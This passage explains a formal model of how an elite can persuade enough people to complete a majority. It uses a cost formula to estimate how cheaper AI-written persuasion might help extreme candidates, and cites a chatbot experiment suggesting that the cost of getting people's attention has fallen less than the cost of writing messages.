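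Every policy in Kunievsky's model has majority support, so majority rule is never broken. But majority rule no longer protects what the public originally wanted, because the elite can persuade enough people to complete a majority. How far this applies to elections is uncertain. Policies in the model don't lie on a line, so an evenly divided public may disagree only mildly. Also, only the elite in power can persuade anyone in the model, whereas in elections rival candidates campaign at the same time.

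The cost formula gives a rough idea of how cheaper persuasion would help an extreme candidate. If costs grow with the square of the share of voters converted, the candidate at 1.0 in the earlier bell-curve table, who needs 16% of voters, must spend four times as much as the one at 0.6, who needs 8%. If each shift cost a tenth as much, a campaign with a fixed budget could convert about three times as many people, such as 8% of voters instead of 2.5%.

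AI has made messages far cheaper to write, but the cost in this formula also includes getting people's attention. In their experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to use a chatbot for eight weeks, and four in ten never encountered the argument, which suggests that the cost of getting attention has fallen much less.
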